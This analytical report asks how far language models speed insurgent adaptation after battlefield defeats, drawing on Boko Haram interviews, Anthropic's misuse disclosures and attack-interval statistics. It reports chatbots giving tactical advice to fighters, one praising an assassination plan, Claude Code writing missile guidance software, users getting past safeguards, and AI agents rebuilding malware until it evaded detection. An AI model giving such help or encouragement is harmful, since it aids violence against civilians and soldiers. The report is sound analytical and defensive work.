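# Measuring whether language models speed insurgent adaptation after battlefield failures

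## The question and the terms it needs

Armed groups, organised non-state forces that use violence for political ends, often change how they fight after a defeat. They may get the idea from survivors, an allied group, a captured manual or a foreign trainer. Some groups now also ask a language model, an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that is trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that their commanders did this. One of them, quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, recalled that the group sent 200 fighters, lost 60, and learned with the help of AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Juelich's study did not measure how much the tools improved the group's capabilities.

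It is hard to tell afterwards what difference the chatbot made. It may have brought the change forward by weeks, or led the commanders to a better plan than they would have reached alone. But the commanders had just lost nearly a third of a force, and they might have sent fewer men next time even without the chatbot. The fighter could describe all three cases in much the same words.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that when an organisation adopts AI and improves at the same time, the improvement may have another cause, such as a reorganisation in the same months or unusually motivated staff. In Boko Haram's case, an obvious alternative explanation is the foreign jihadists who came to its camps to teach commanders how to use the tools, since they may well have brought tactical advice too.

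### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with a model and what they could have done without it. An uplift assessment is a test or review that estimates how much harmful capability a model adds for a given kind of user. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the model, given the other help available. Nobody can observe it directly, because a commander who consulted a chatbot cannot also face the same situation without one.

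Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

The people without the model keep web search, documentation and the other resources they would normally have. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold gain. If people score zero without the model, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite, meaning that someone has gained a capability they lacked altogether. Their example is a novice in biology. An insurgent group is different because it already knows how to fight and will often find some answer to a setback eventually. Its baseline is seldom zero, so the model is more likely to save it days or somewhat improve its answer.

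Measuring how much a chatbot helped a unit requires specifying what outside help, if any, the unit would otherwise have had. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit carries food along the same road once a week and keeps losing men there. It would need 62 days to solve the problem from its own experience, 58 with a search engine, 56 with a good manual, 53 with a chatbot and 45 with a foreign trainer. The chatbot then saves nine days compared with no outside help, five compared with the search engine and three compared with the manual, but takes eight days longer than the trainer.

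Even that list is too simple, since a group rarely replaces one source of help with another. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such experiments and heard that people add language models to the tools they already use. Some of the experiments allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. Readers who do not know what the comparison group had can badly misread the result. If the road unit already has its trainer, the useful comparison is between the trainer alone and the trainer with a chatbot.

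The baseline also changes, because a group that loses access to one company's chatbot can turn to another's, or to an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds little risk, though most evaluations still do not compare models systematically against what is available. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a single model, but an analyst studying what chatbots as a whole have done for insurgents needs a different counterfactual, because ten successive models could each add almost nothing to the one before and still leave a group far better advised than it was with no model.

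They may also need different outcomes. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed the cases of hostile AI use that were public at the time and found none in which AI appeared to provide techniques that would have been difficult to obtain by other means. That finding bears on whether a group could have done something at all, but not on whether AI helped it do so sooner. Company policies can also leave out speed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy's threshold of "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. This threshold specifies a comparison, but the paper faults it for not defining how much uplift is material.

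Some organisations use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, some only for help to malicious users, and OpenAI, according to *Principles and Guidelines*, has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. To avoid this confusion, *Principles and Guidelines* proposes that a claim must be able to complete a sentence stating who did what task, with what access to AI, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. For the road unit, the sentence might read: "Among this group's supply units, access to a chatbot shortened the time to a working solution by nine days, compared with units relying on their own experience, over one dry season." The fighter's recollection does not provide most of this information.

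### Adaptation, innovation and diffusion

A tactical adaptation is a change in how a group fights, made in response to a setback or to the opponent's behaviour. The road unit makes one if it starts crossing at a different hour. A tactical innovation is a group's first use of a method that is new to it, whether invented or copied. The unit innovates if it later gives up the road and moves its food by river, which nobody in the group has done before. Diffusion is the spread of a method from one unit to another, as when a second unit in the next valley also takes up boats.

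These categories overlap. The boats are both an innovation and an adaptation, because the losses on the road prompted them. The second unit may never have lost a man and may simply like the idea.

A group can change its behaviour without learning anything. *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson et al., 2005), a RAND study of how terrorist groups learn, counts a change as learning only if it is sustained, benefits the group and involves intentional action at some point, such as seeking new knowledge or judging which habits to keep. If floods close the road a unit uses and its losses stop, an outside observer sees a new pattern of movement and fewer casualties, even though the unit has not solved the problem that caused the losses.

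Writers on the subject define "adaptation" and "innovation" differently. *Adaptation Under Fire*, a book on how militaries change in wartime, uses "adaptation" for change under the pressure of war and "innovation" for change in peacetime, according to Diplomatic Courier's review. By that definition, an insurgent group at war could hardly innovate. *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) counts the improvement of an existing capability as innovation, but observes that terrorists mostly emulate and adapt, since the technologies they use are never completely new. Lubrano, a researcher quoted in a GNET article on drones, holds that adaptation, emulation and improvisation lead to innovation only if the group reworks substantial parts of how it operates. These definitions would produce quite different counts of innovations in the same war, so a rise in "innovation" after chatbots arrive means little unless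 the definition is known.

Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied the diffusion of suicide attacks and found that adoption depended on links between groups and on how much an organisation had to change to use the method. A chatbot might substitute for some of those links by describing a method to a group with no allies who know it. It seems less likely to make a reluctant organisation reorganise.

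### One adaptation cycle

The adaptation lag is the time from a setback or countermeasure to the group's first effective response. A countermeasure is a step one side takes to make the other side's method less effective, such as the patrol that began watching the road. State armies have the same lag. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) describes a gap in Western forces between recognising a problem, identifying a solution, and spreading and using it.

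The table splits the road unit's 62 days into steps. The figures are invented and include no outside help.

| Step | Days | Can information shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 14 | Slightly; it depends on honest reports |
| Find its cause | 7 | Partly; local facts are still necessary |
| Think of a response | 3 | Yes |
| Obtain materials | 21 | Slightly; it depends on money and supplies |
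| Train | 10 | Partly; it depends on practice and discipline |
| Try it | 7 | No, but good advice may mean fewer tries |
| Spread it | After the lag ends | Partly; it depends on links between units |

The unit needs two weeks to notice the problem because one ambush can be bad luck, and the pattern is clear only after two more weekly crossings. A commander who punishes bad news will take longer to notice. Jackson and colleagues stress that a group has to be open-minded enough to see that an approach has stopped working. A chatbot can work only from what its users tell it. Once the unit asks, it can quickly list possible causes and responses, but it cannot determine whether somebody in the village is talking to the army.

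Boats then take money and time, and men who have read about handling a loaded boat in the dark still have to do it. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) distinguishes abstract technical knowledge from practical knowledge gained through experience, and disputes the common view that the internet lets terrorists do without training camps. Jackson and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words. The Provisional IRA, the Irish republican armed group, reportedly got plans for mortars from military reference books, but had to develop the expertise to make the weapons work and use them well.

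Even good training may fail when a group first uses it. Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, received antitank missiles and training from its state sponsors. Jackson and colleagues report that using the missiles as taught left the group badly exposed to counterattack, so it had to develop its own way of using them. The foreign trainer in the road example may therefore save fewer than the 17 days he appears to save.

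If a chatbot cuts the time the unit takes to find the cause and think of a response from ten days to one, the lag falls from 62 days to 53, or by about 15 per cent. Even instant, perfect advice on those two steps could save only ten days. The proportion changes with the kind of adaptation. If the unit only changes the hour at which it crosses, it needs no boats and little training, so the unaided lag is 31 days and the same nine-day saving is 29 per cent of it. Information should therefore matter most where a group can change its plans without buying or practising much.

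The larger effect may come from avoiding failures. If the first response does not work, the unit has to think again, obtain new materials, retrain and wait for another crossing, which takes 41 days at the same pace. A chatbot that helps the unit avoid one bad idea saves more than four times as much time as one that only answers quickly. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that one former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." It is plausible that AI helps units avoid failed attempts, but the fighter's confidence does not show that its answers are accurate, and a fluent wrong answer would add 41 days.

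The first unit's lag ends before the method spreads, but the spread determines how much the whole group gains. Jackson and colleagues treat learning as four processes: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. Distribution and storage let the group keep a method when the people who worked it out die or leave. Distribution is also risky for a clandestine group, because the security services may intercept its messages.

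### Faster adaptation and other kinds of harm

Faster adaptation means a shorter lag, but not necessarily more frequent or deadlier attacks. The road unit could solve its problem in half the time and attack no more often because it has no more recruits or ammunition than before. Attacks may instead increase because a group has new money or the government has withdrawn. A group could also make its attacks deadlier by getting a more powerful bomb from a supplier, while still responding to setbacks as slowly as before.

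Better decisions can even slow adaptation. A commander who spends an extra week questioning a chatbot may choose a much sounder plan but lengthen the lag. A good decision can also reduce the number of attacks, as when a commander calls off a hopeless assault. Experiments can measure such outcomes separately. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, compared people using the internet with people who also had language models, and analysed the time they took separately from whether they succeeded. Records of a war mix these outcomes with the effects of whatever the other side was doing at the time.

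Most uplift assessments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments that Vaccaro and colleagues quote from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all concern these threats.

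## What fighters and case files say about AI use

The fullest evidence that an insurgent group has used chatbots in ordinary fighting comes from Antonia Juelich's *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were well placed to have used the tools or acted on their answers.

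Twenty-seven people gave 57 interviews, so Juelich met at least some of them more than once. Repeat interviews help a researcher notice when a story changes, but there are still only 27 witnesses. She told a reporter for France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade, and that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to open up. HSToday's detailed summary omits how she found or chose the interviewees. Their selection affects any claim about how common the practice was, because a researcher who looks for former members with something to say about AI will hear about it more often than one who interviews former members regardless of what they know about it.

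Press accounts also differ on when she held the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026, while France 24 puts the most recent in mid-2025. All three are consistent with some interviews in 2025, and the earliest dates may be those of the events rather than the interviews.

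The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that the methods interviewees described generally run through the end of 2024. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Boko Haram used AI as recently as mid-2025. A fighter might therefore have been recalling something from either a few months or two to three years before the interview. The chatbots he remembered are now several generations old.

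Before Juelich's study, researchers had mostly inferred jihadist use of AI from traces online. A 2025 GNET article described African armed groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and mentioned that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. Juelich's interviewees described much more extensive use. Both accounts can be accurate, since a commander's conversation with a chatbot about a failed raid would not appear in public posts.

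Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the factions' adoption of AI tools had been "faster, more extensive, and more systematic" than she expected. But they could have adopted the tools quickly and still recovered from defeats at their old pace.

### Who asked the questions

Foreign jihadists brought AI tools into the camps. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander told Juelich that visitors the fighters called "the white guys" taught a workshop from a big screen in 2023 or 2024. Chow reports that the commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before then. The trainers supplied laptops, accounts and follow-up help. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

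Both factions then set up AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. The units trained commanders, questioned several chatbots and turned the answers into advice for the chain of command. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they gave their questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who asked the chatbot and passed back an answer.

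Fighters who reported that AI had recommended something had often not read the recommendation themselves. They had heard it from a commander, who might have heard it from the unit, and any of these people could have added their own ideas. One former member, explaining why the group's bombs had become more powerful, told Juelich that "then they studied it". He could presumably tell that the explosions were bigger, but he may have known the reason only second-hand.

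The foreign trainers also remained involved. According to HSToday, selected users learned to ask them for help when a chatbot refused to answer. The advice that reached a fighter could therefore combine a model's answer, the judgement of the specialists who asked the question and the experience of a foreign jihadist. Comparing the group before and after 2023 would measure the combined effect of all three, and no interviewee could see how the group would have done with the trainers and specialists but without AI.

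This arrangement may not make a group faster. A chatbot answers in seconds, but a question from a remote camp has to reach somebody with a laptop, and the answer has to travel back. If the message takes four days each way, it matters little whether finding the answer takes a minute or an afternoon. But former members described using AI during operations as well as before and after them, which suggests that some commanders could get answers quickly.

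A central unit has a clearer advantage in spreading and storing what the group learns. When a second commander brings a problem the unit has already worked on, it can give him the earlier answer and tell him what happened when somebody tried it. Juelich's findings suggest that this arrangement makes the capability more durable than any single member's knowledge. A permanent staff that collected lessons would provide some of that benefit even if it used only manuals and a search engine.

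### Smaller units after heavy losses

The fighter who described the loss of 60 of 200 men told Juelich that the group had also learned more about well-coordinated attacks and the use of smaller units. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* identifies him as a former ISWAP member and attributes the lesson to AI-assisted analysis. Other interviewees described asking chatbots to review failed attacks, so the analysis may well have been such a review.

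It is unclear from his words whether the idea of a smaller force came from the chatbot or from the commanders. If it came from the chatbot, that may have saved them some time in thinking of a response. If the commanders already had the idea and the chatbot's answer only supported it, the answer may still have mattered, because a commander who favoured small units could use it to win an argument with colleagues who did not.

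The group could have got this idea from many other sources. Small, dispersed units are standard in guerrilla warfare, and manuals on the subject are easy to find. Survivors of the attack could have explained what went wrong when 200 men advanced together, or the Islamic State's trainers could have suggested the change. Juelich thinks that AI know-how reached Boko Haram through the same routes by which armed groups have long shared battlefield tactics. According to ASIS International, her study also describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable violent non-state groups, which makes it harder to assume that its commanders needed a chatbot to adapt.

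The fighter's account also does not show that the new tactic worked better. A force of 20 cannot lose 60 men, so deaths per attack would fall even if the small attacks achieved nothing. Suppose the group replaced one attack by 200 men with ten attacks by 20 men, losing six in each. It would still lose 60 men, or 30 per cent of those it sent. The change would help only if the ten attacks together achieved more than the large one, or if a smaller share of the men were killed.

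Another problem is that commanders are most likely to look for new advice after an unusually bad day, when the next attack will probably go less badly whatever they do. A group that lost 60 men in one attack would usually do somewhat better in the next one, with or without a chatbot's advice. To separate this effect from the chatbot's, an analyst would need results from many attacks, including some after which nobody sought advice.

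The fighter did not say when his group lost the 60 men or when it first succeeded with 20, so the adaptation lag can't be estimated from his account. His phrase "sometimes makes sense" also suggests that the group did not switch entirely to small units. If so, an analyst would have trouble dating the change even with a complete list of the group's attacks.

### The trench

In the other episode, Boko Haram fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base, but the defensive trench around it stopped them. They regrouped and asked AI for help before attacking again, The New York Times reports. Ingram gives more detail in *The Handler Was the App*. A commander had seen a film in which a motorcycle made a long jump. He described the trench and the group's motorcycles to a chatbot, which gave him steps to follow. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles, riders practised jumping trenches they had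 dug, and the fighters took the base.

By this account, the idea came from the film, and the cause of the failure was plain because the men could see the trench that had stopped them. The chatbot helped the commander judge whether his idea was practical. Without an answer, he might have dropped the idea or sent the riders out on motorcycles that could not make the jump.

A good mechanic or an experienced off-road rider could have answered much the same question. The group could also have learned by trial and error, though with more damaged motorcycles and injured men. In response to the study, AI companies have pointed out that much of this information is "dual use", meaning that it also serves legitimate purposes, and The New York Times gives learning to jump a motorcycle as an example. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have given the group anything it could not have found elsewhere,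 but we can't tell from this how long the group would otherwise have taken to find it.

The riders still had to practise and the mechanics still had to do their work, but the chatbot could have shortened both if its advice spared them some failed modifications. Estimating that saving would require knowing how many modifications they tried, how many they would have tried without advice, and how long each one took. The published story is a single account that ends with the base falling. The base may have fallen partly for other reasons, such as a smaller garrison or a better-planned approach.

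The New York Times placed the failed attack "a couple of years" before July 2026, and the methods in the study generally run to the end of 2024. If both are right, the group may have gone from the failed assault to the successful one within about a year. Because "a couple of years" is imprecise, that estimate is only a rough upper limit.

The lag may also need to be measured from an earlier date. Ingram writes that fighters had been dying at the ditches around Nigerian bases, and ADF Magazine refers to several attacks that trenches had stopped. In an invented example, the first deaths at a trench came in January 2023, the commander asked the chatbot in June 2024 and the base fell in August 2024. The lag from the first setback is then 19 months. Measuring from the chatbot conversation instead would give two months and make the technology look much more effective.

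The 17 months before the conversation may overstate how slowly the group solved problems on its own, because the commander may have seen the film only in May 2024, or the base may have become a priority only that spring. Other things changed along with the group's access to AI, and one episode is not enough to separate the effects.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

The two rival factions probably used chatbots in roughly the way their former members described. Interviewees from both factions described similar arrangements, including outside training and specialist units. They also named the commercial products they used and described who could use them. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

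The fighters' judgements about how much the chatbots helped deserve less confidence. Ingram notes that the study relies on field testimony rather than server logs, and that there is no forensic proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal. A fighter who knows that his side eventually took the base will tend to remember the advice that came before it as decisive and forget the questions that produced nothing useful. Even people doing ordinary office work can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

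The incentives of former fighters could bias their stories in either direction. Some may want to please a foreign researcher who has come to hear about AI, or to show that they were close to something important. Fighters can also make themselves seem less responsible for a deadly plan by blaming a machine or a foreign trainer. But a specialist who fears prosecution has good reason to play down what he knew and did. It is hard to say which of these incentives matters most across the 27 people.

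The interviews also leave out fighters who died, including any who were killed because they acted on a chatbot's confidently worded wrong answer. If good advice tended to save units and bad advice tended to destroy them, the survivors would remember mostly good advice. People who were still in the group are missing as well, and they may have had a different experience with later models.

The tool's prestige could also lead fighters to give it too much credit. Foreigners had travelled to the camps to teach it. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders placed significant value on AI and restricted it to trusted, trained operators. One former commander told Juelich that a chatbot was "like a human robot", and another mentioned it in the same sentence as God. A commander would find it awkward to report that the AI's answer was something his deputy had already suggested. The deputy would probably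 find that his own idea was better received if he said it came from the AI.

Juelich's claims are more limited than some of the headlines. According to HSToday, her study does not measure the size of the gain or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes the study as stating that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, which no single improvement would have made possible. But a group could have obtained some of these improvements from trainers, suppliers or recruits, so it does not follow that the attacks depended on AI.

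Other researchers describe the effect in similarly modest terms. Klein, in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups*, calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves capabilities groups already have. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views fit the interviews well, but they also fit a wide range of effects, because a multiplier can be 1.05 or 3, and small gains can add up to a large one over a long war.

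### How the companies replied

Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google on her findings before publication. Karl Ryan, a Google spokesman, told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found that the responses "were neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". This reasonably addresses the worry that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave out a usable weapon design, but it is less helpful for a case like the trench, where a fairly general answer may have been all the mechanics needed.

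OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its systems refuse requests to build weapons or facilitate violence, and that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic described automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and added that "no single company can counter these threats alone". These measures may well catch someone who asks how to make a bomb, but a question about motorcycle repair or why a plan failed contains much less for them to detect unless the user explains its purpose.

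AI companies also generally said that their safeguards had become stronger since 2024. Juelich's study did not assess whether the fighters' methods would still work. However, the US Government Accountability Office tested four leading chatbots in spring 2026, and its staff got past the safeguards of all four and obtained feasible information for attacks (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026).

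None of the companies' quoted replies gives a date, a number of accounts or an example of a conversation, although the companies are the most likely to hold such records. Chat logs could clarify much of what is vague in the interviews, such as when a commander first asked about the trench, what he already had in mind, and whether he came back with a new problem a week later. An analyst would still need military records to establish when the first men died at a trench or when the base fell.

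Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, similarly told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may detect suspicious users, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers may learn things from interviews, but nobody has a way to combine this information. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it securely. There would still be gaps, because the factions used several companies' products and moved between accounts, so one commander's questions could be spread over four sets of logs under names that nobody connects.

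### Attackers who acted alone

Investigations of individual attackers can produce the dated records that the Boko Haram interviews lack. After a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT while planning. A suspect's phone or account may preserve each question and the time he asked it, so investigators do not have to rely on anyone's memory.

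These cases differ from insurgent adaptation, however. The soldier made one attack and died. He had no earlier defeat to learn from, no opponent who had changed tactics in response to him, and no second unit to teach. His questions to ChatGPT could show how he prepared, and perhaps how long a particular step took, but not how quickly an organisation recovers from failure.

In some cases the chatbot gave encouragement but little technical advice. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a man who told a chatbot that he aimed to assassinate the Queen. It praised the idea and assured him that he could succeed, even at Windsor Castle. Ingram reports that a lawsuit against Google alleges that Gemini sent an armed Florida man to intercept a truck that never came. The case is unproven, and Google says that it built Gemini not to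 encourage violence. These cases raise serious questions about how chatbots affect vulnerable people, but such encouragement has little to do with tactical learning.

By July 2026, a public tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that works with the UN, had logged more than 30 cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant to terrorism or mass violence. According to Ingram, the cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The number of tools suggests that the problem is not limited to one careless company. The death count covers attacks in which somebody used AI, and some or all of those deaths might have happened without it.

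A rising count of plots involving AI is also hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber, which found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use a chatbot rises from 5 to 30 per cent, largely because chatbot use has grown among people in general. The count would rise from five to 30 even though the number of plots, and perhaps the time it takes to prepare one, had not changed. The count will rise further as police learn to look for chatbot conversations.

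A researcher could learn about speed from such cases only by comparing how long plotters who used AI and similar plotters who did not took to get from the first serious step to an attempt. The results would still describe individuals, whereas an insurgent group has commanders who can punish or hide a failure, and it has to persuade other people to change what they do.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

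The closest thing to a logged case of an armed group learning from failure comes from Yemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case is a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance and control software for missiles. GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) describes how the cell ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a separate job, such as writing code or checking it.

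The weapons cell in Yemen had three programmes, including one for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Abraham reports in *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* that the cell also used Claude for troubleshooting after the test. According to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), the cell did not field an operational device.

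In this case, the cell put questions to an AI system after a failed rocket test, and a company has records of those questions. The records are much better evidence than a recollection of events two years earlier. But Anthropic disrupted the cell's activity, and no one has reported a successful rocket since. The end of the lag is therefore unknown, and one can say only that the cell had not solved the problem by the time it lost access. A failed test also differs from a lost battle because no enemy is changing its behaviour at the same time.

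It is not certain which group was responsible. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, points out that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi", whereas the Associated Press referred to users in Houthi-held Yemen. GNET treats the case as one of Houthi use. The group's identity affects any estimate of what it could have done without Claude. The Houthis have Iran's backing and might have obtained engineering help from there, so Claude would have partly replaced people they could already ask. A small cell with no sponsor might have been unable to write the software at all, in which case the same assistance would have been a much larger gain.

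According to GNET, the cell's use of Claude was the first publicly documented case of a non-state group using a commercial coding tool so extensively in place of engineers. Claude seems to have done work for which the cell would otherwise have needed engineers. How well it did that work is unclear, because the rocket failed and a failed test alone does not show whether the fault lay in the software, the motor or something else. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's account: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. All six involve developing weapons, so they cannot confirm what Boko Haram's fighters said about changing tactics.

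Anthropic assesses the uplift AI gives to cyberattacks in terms of speed, scale and depth. One of its cyber cases comes very close to a complete cycle of adaptation. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software. When a product had detected it, the agents rebuilt the software and retested it until it passed.

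In that case a countermeasure directly triggers the response, and the machine does nearly all the work in between. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Unlike an insurgent unit, the hackers could test a new version immediately and without risk, and copy it at no cost when it worked. Boko Haram's commander had to wait for mechanics and riders, and he could not be sure the answer was right until his men attacked the base again.

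## How quickly armed groups improve with repeated attacks

Armed groups were getting faster at attacking long before chatbots existed, so anyone who credits a chatbot with an improvement needs to know how much the group would normally have improved by that stage. Databases covering thousands of attacks might provide that baseline, which a single case such as the motorcycle attack can't. Researchers have mostly used these databases to study the time between attacks. They agree that this time tends to shrink, but disagree about why.

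### Shorter gaps between fatal days

A learning curve is a formula for how time, cost or error falls as attempts accumulate. Aircraft factories and surgical teams, for instance, tend to get faster the more often they repeat a job. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, fitted such a curve to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. They called a day fatal if hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province, and described the intervals between fatal days with this formula:

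τ_n = τ_1 n^(−b)

Here τ_1 is the interval between the first two fatal days, and τ_n is the interval between the nth fatal day and the next. The exponent b sets how fast the intervals shrink. If b is zero, they stay the same, and if it is negative, they lengthen.

If 100 days pass between the first two fatal days, the tenth interval is about 32 days when b is 0.5 and about 20 days when b is 0.7. The eleventh fatal day then comes about 502 days after the first when b is 0.5, and about 397 days after it when b is 0.7.

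Johnson and colleagues took the deaths from iCasualties, a public website that lists coalition losses. Their data run from 2001 for Afghanistan and 2003 for Iraq to summer 2010. They fitted a separate curve to each province and got values of b scattered around 0.5, with a few above 1. Attacks sped up most where τ_1, the gap between the first two fatal days, was long. Across the Afghan provinces, a straight line relating b to the logarithm of τ_1 had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

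That R² describes how closely b and τ_1 were correlated across provinces, not how closely the attacks followed the curve. Individual intervals scattered a good deal around it. Still, the line let Johnson and colleagues predict fatal days years in advance from the first interval alone, and even their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude.

The line also implies that every province's curve passes through roughly the same point, an interval of about 24 days before the 12th or 13th later fatal day. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this pattern arose because insurgents in different provinces were fighting the same opponent and copied each other's successful tactics. Some of the pattern may be a by-product of the fitting, though, because an estimate that starts a province's curve too high also tends to make it fall too steeply.

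The curve has exceptions that matter if it is used as a baseline. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve, so the typical value of b describes places where the insurgents were already succeeding. In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days generally lengthened after the surge, when the United States sent more troops. In Afghanistan, the later fatal days tended to come after the dates the formula predicted, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

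The version they published in *Science* added suicide bombings and 3,143 terrorist attacks from other conflicts. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the paper also reported that the rate of fatal attacks held steady in Kabul and in Zabul Province. Attacks with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), such as roadside bombs, sped up less than other attacks. Johnson's team thought the coalition had adapted better to IEDs than to other threats.

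Johnson and colleagues explain the time between attacks by the insurgents' lead over an army that is also adapting, so b does not measure insurgent learning alone. If the army became slower to respond, b could rise without the insurgents learning anything. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, summarised the argument only in terms of the insurgents, saying that the time between attacks falls as they become more proficient.

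### Growth can produce the same curve

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar acceleration in data on 910 terrorist groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008, and attributed it mainly to recruitment. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. Groups that reached 12 attacks typically took 4.4 years to do so.

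Suppose a cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack. A group with one cell attacks every 100 days, while a group with ten cells working independently attacks every ten days on average, even though each cell still takes 100 days. The attack dates would show about the same pace if the group had kept one cell and cut its preparation time to ten days.

In Clauset and Gleditsch's model, each attack attracts recruits, who form new cells and make further attacks. If every attack adds the same number of recruits, the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of attacks so far (k), and the delay between attacks falls as 1/k. Their 10,000 simulated groups followed this curve whether recruitment was fast or slow.

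For the real groups, they estimated that the delay falls as k^(−β), with β = 1.0 ± 0.1. They argue that growth must therefore account for most of the acceleration, because growth and learning together should push the exponent above 1.

This argument is not conclusive. Each new attack might bring in fewer recruits than the last, in which case growth might account for only 0.6 of the exponent and learning for the other 0.4. The medians also fall more slowly than the estimate suggests, since a drop from 124 days to 21 over 25 attacks corresponds to an exponent of about 0.55. This is partly because the database can't record a delay shorter than one day, which the statistical model allows for.

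The evidence on membership is more persuasive. Clauset and Gleditsch used experts' estimates of each group's maximum size, in four broad classes. Among 80 groups with at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005, the larger ones had shorter delays between attacks and more attacks overall. A model that used only the groups' attack records put 59 per cent of them in the right size class, compared with 44 per cent for always guessing the most common class. But each group has only one size estimate, so we can't tell whether it grew before it sped up, or attracted recruits because it had already become more effective.

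Attacks did not get deadlier as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1. This fits growth better than learning, since one would expect a group mastering its methods to kill more people per attack. It is not decisive either, because better security might have offset any improvement, or experienced groups might have preferred small attacks they could repeat.

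Clauset told Scientific American that the pace of attacks in Afghanistan could also depend on the number of militants rather than on learning. But growth alone does not easily explain why IED attacks accelerated more slowly, because a growing insurgency could presumably have made more attacks of every kind. Insurgents may have moved men away from bomb-making, but better countermeasures seem at least as likely an explanation.

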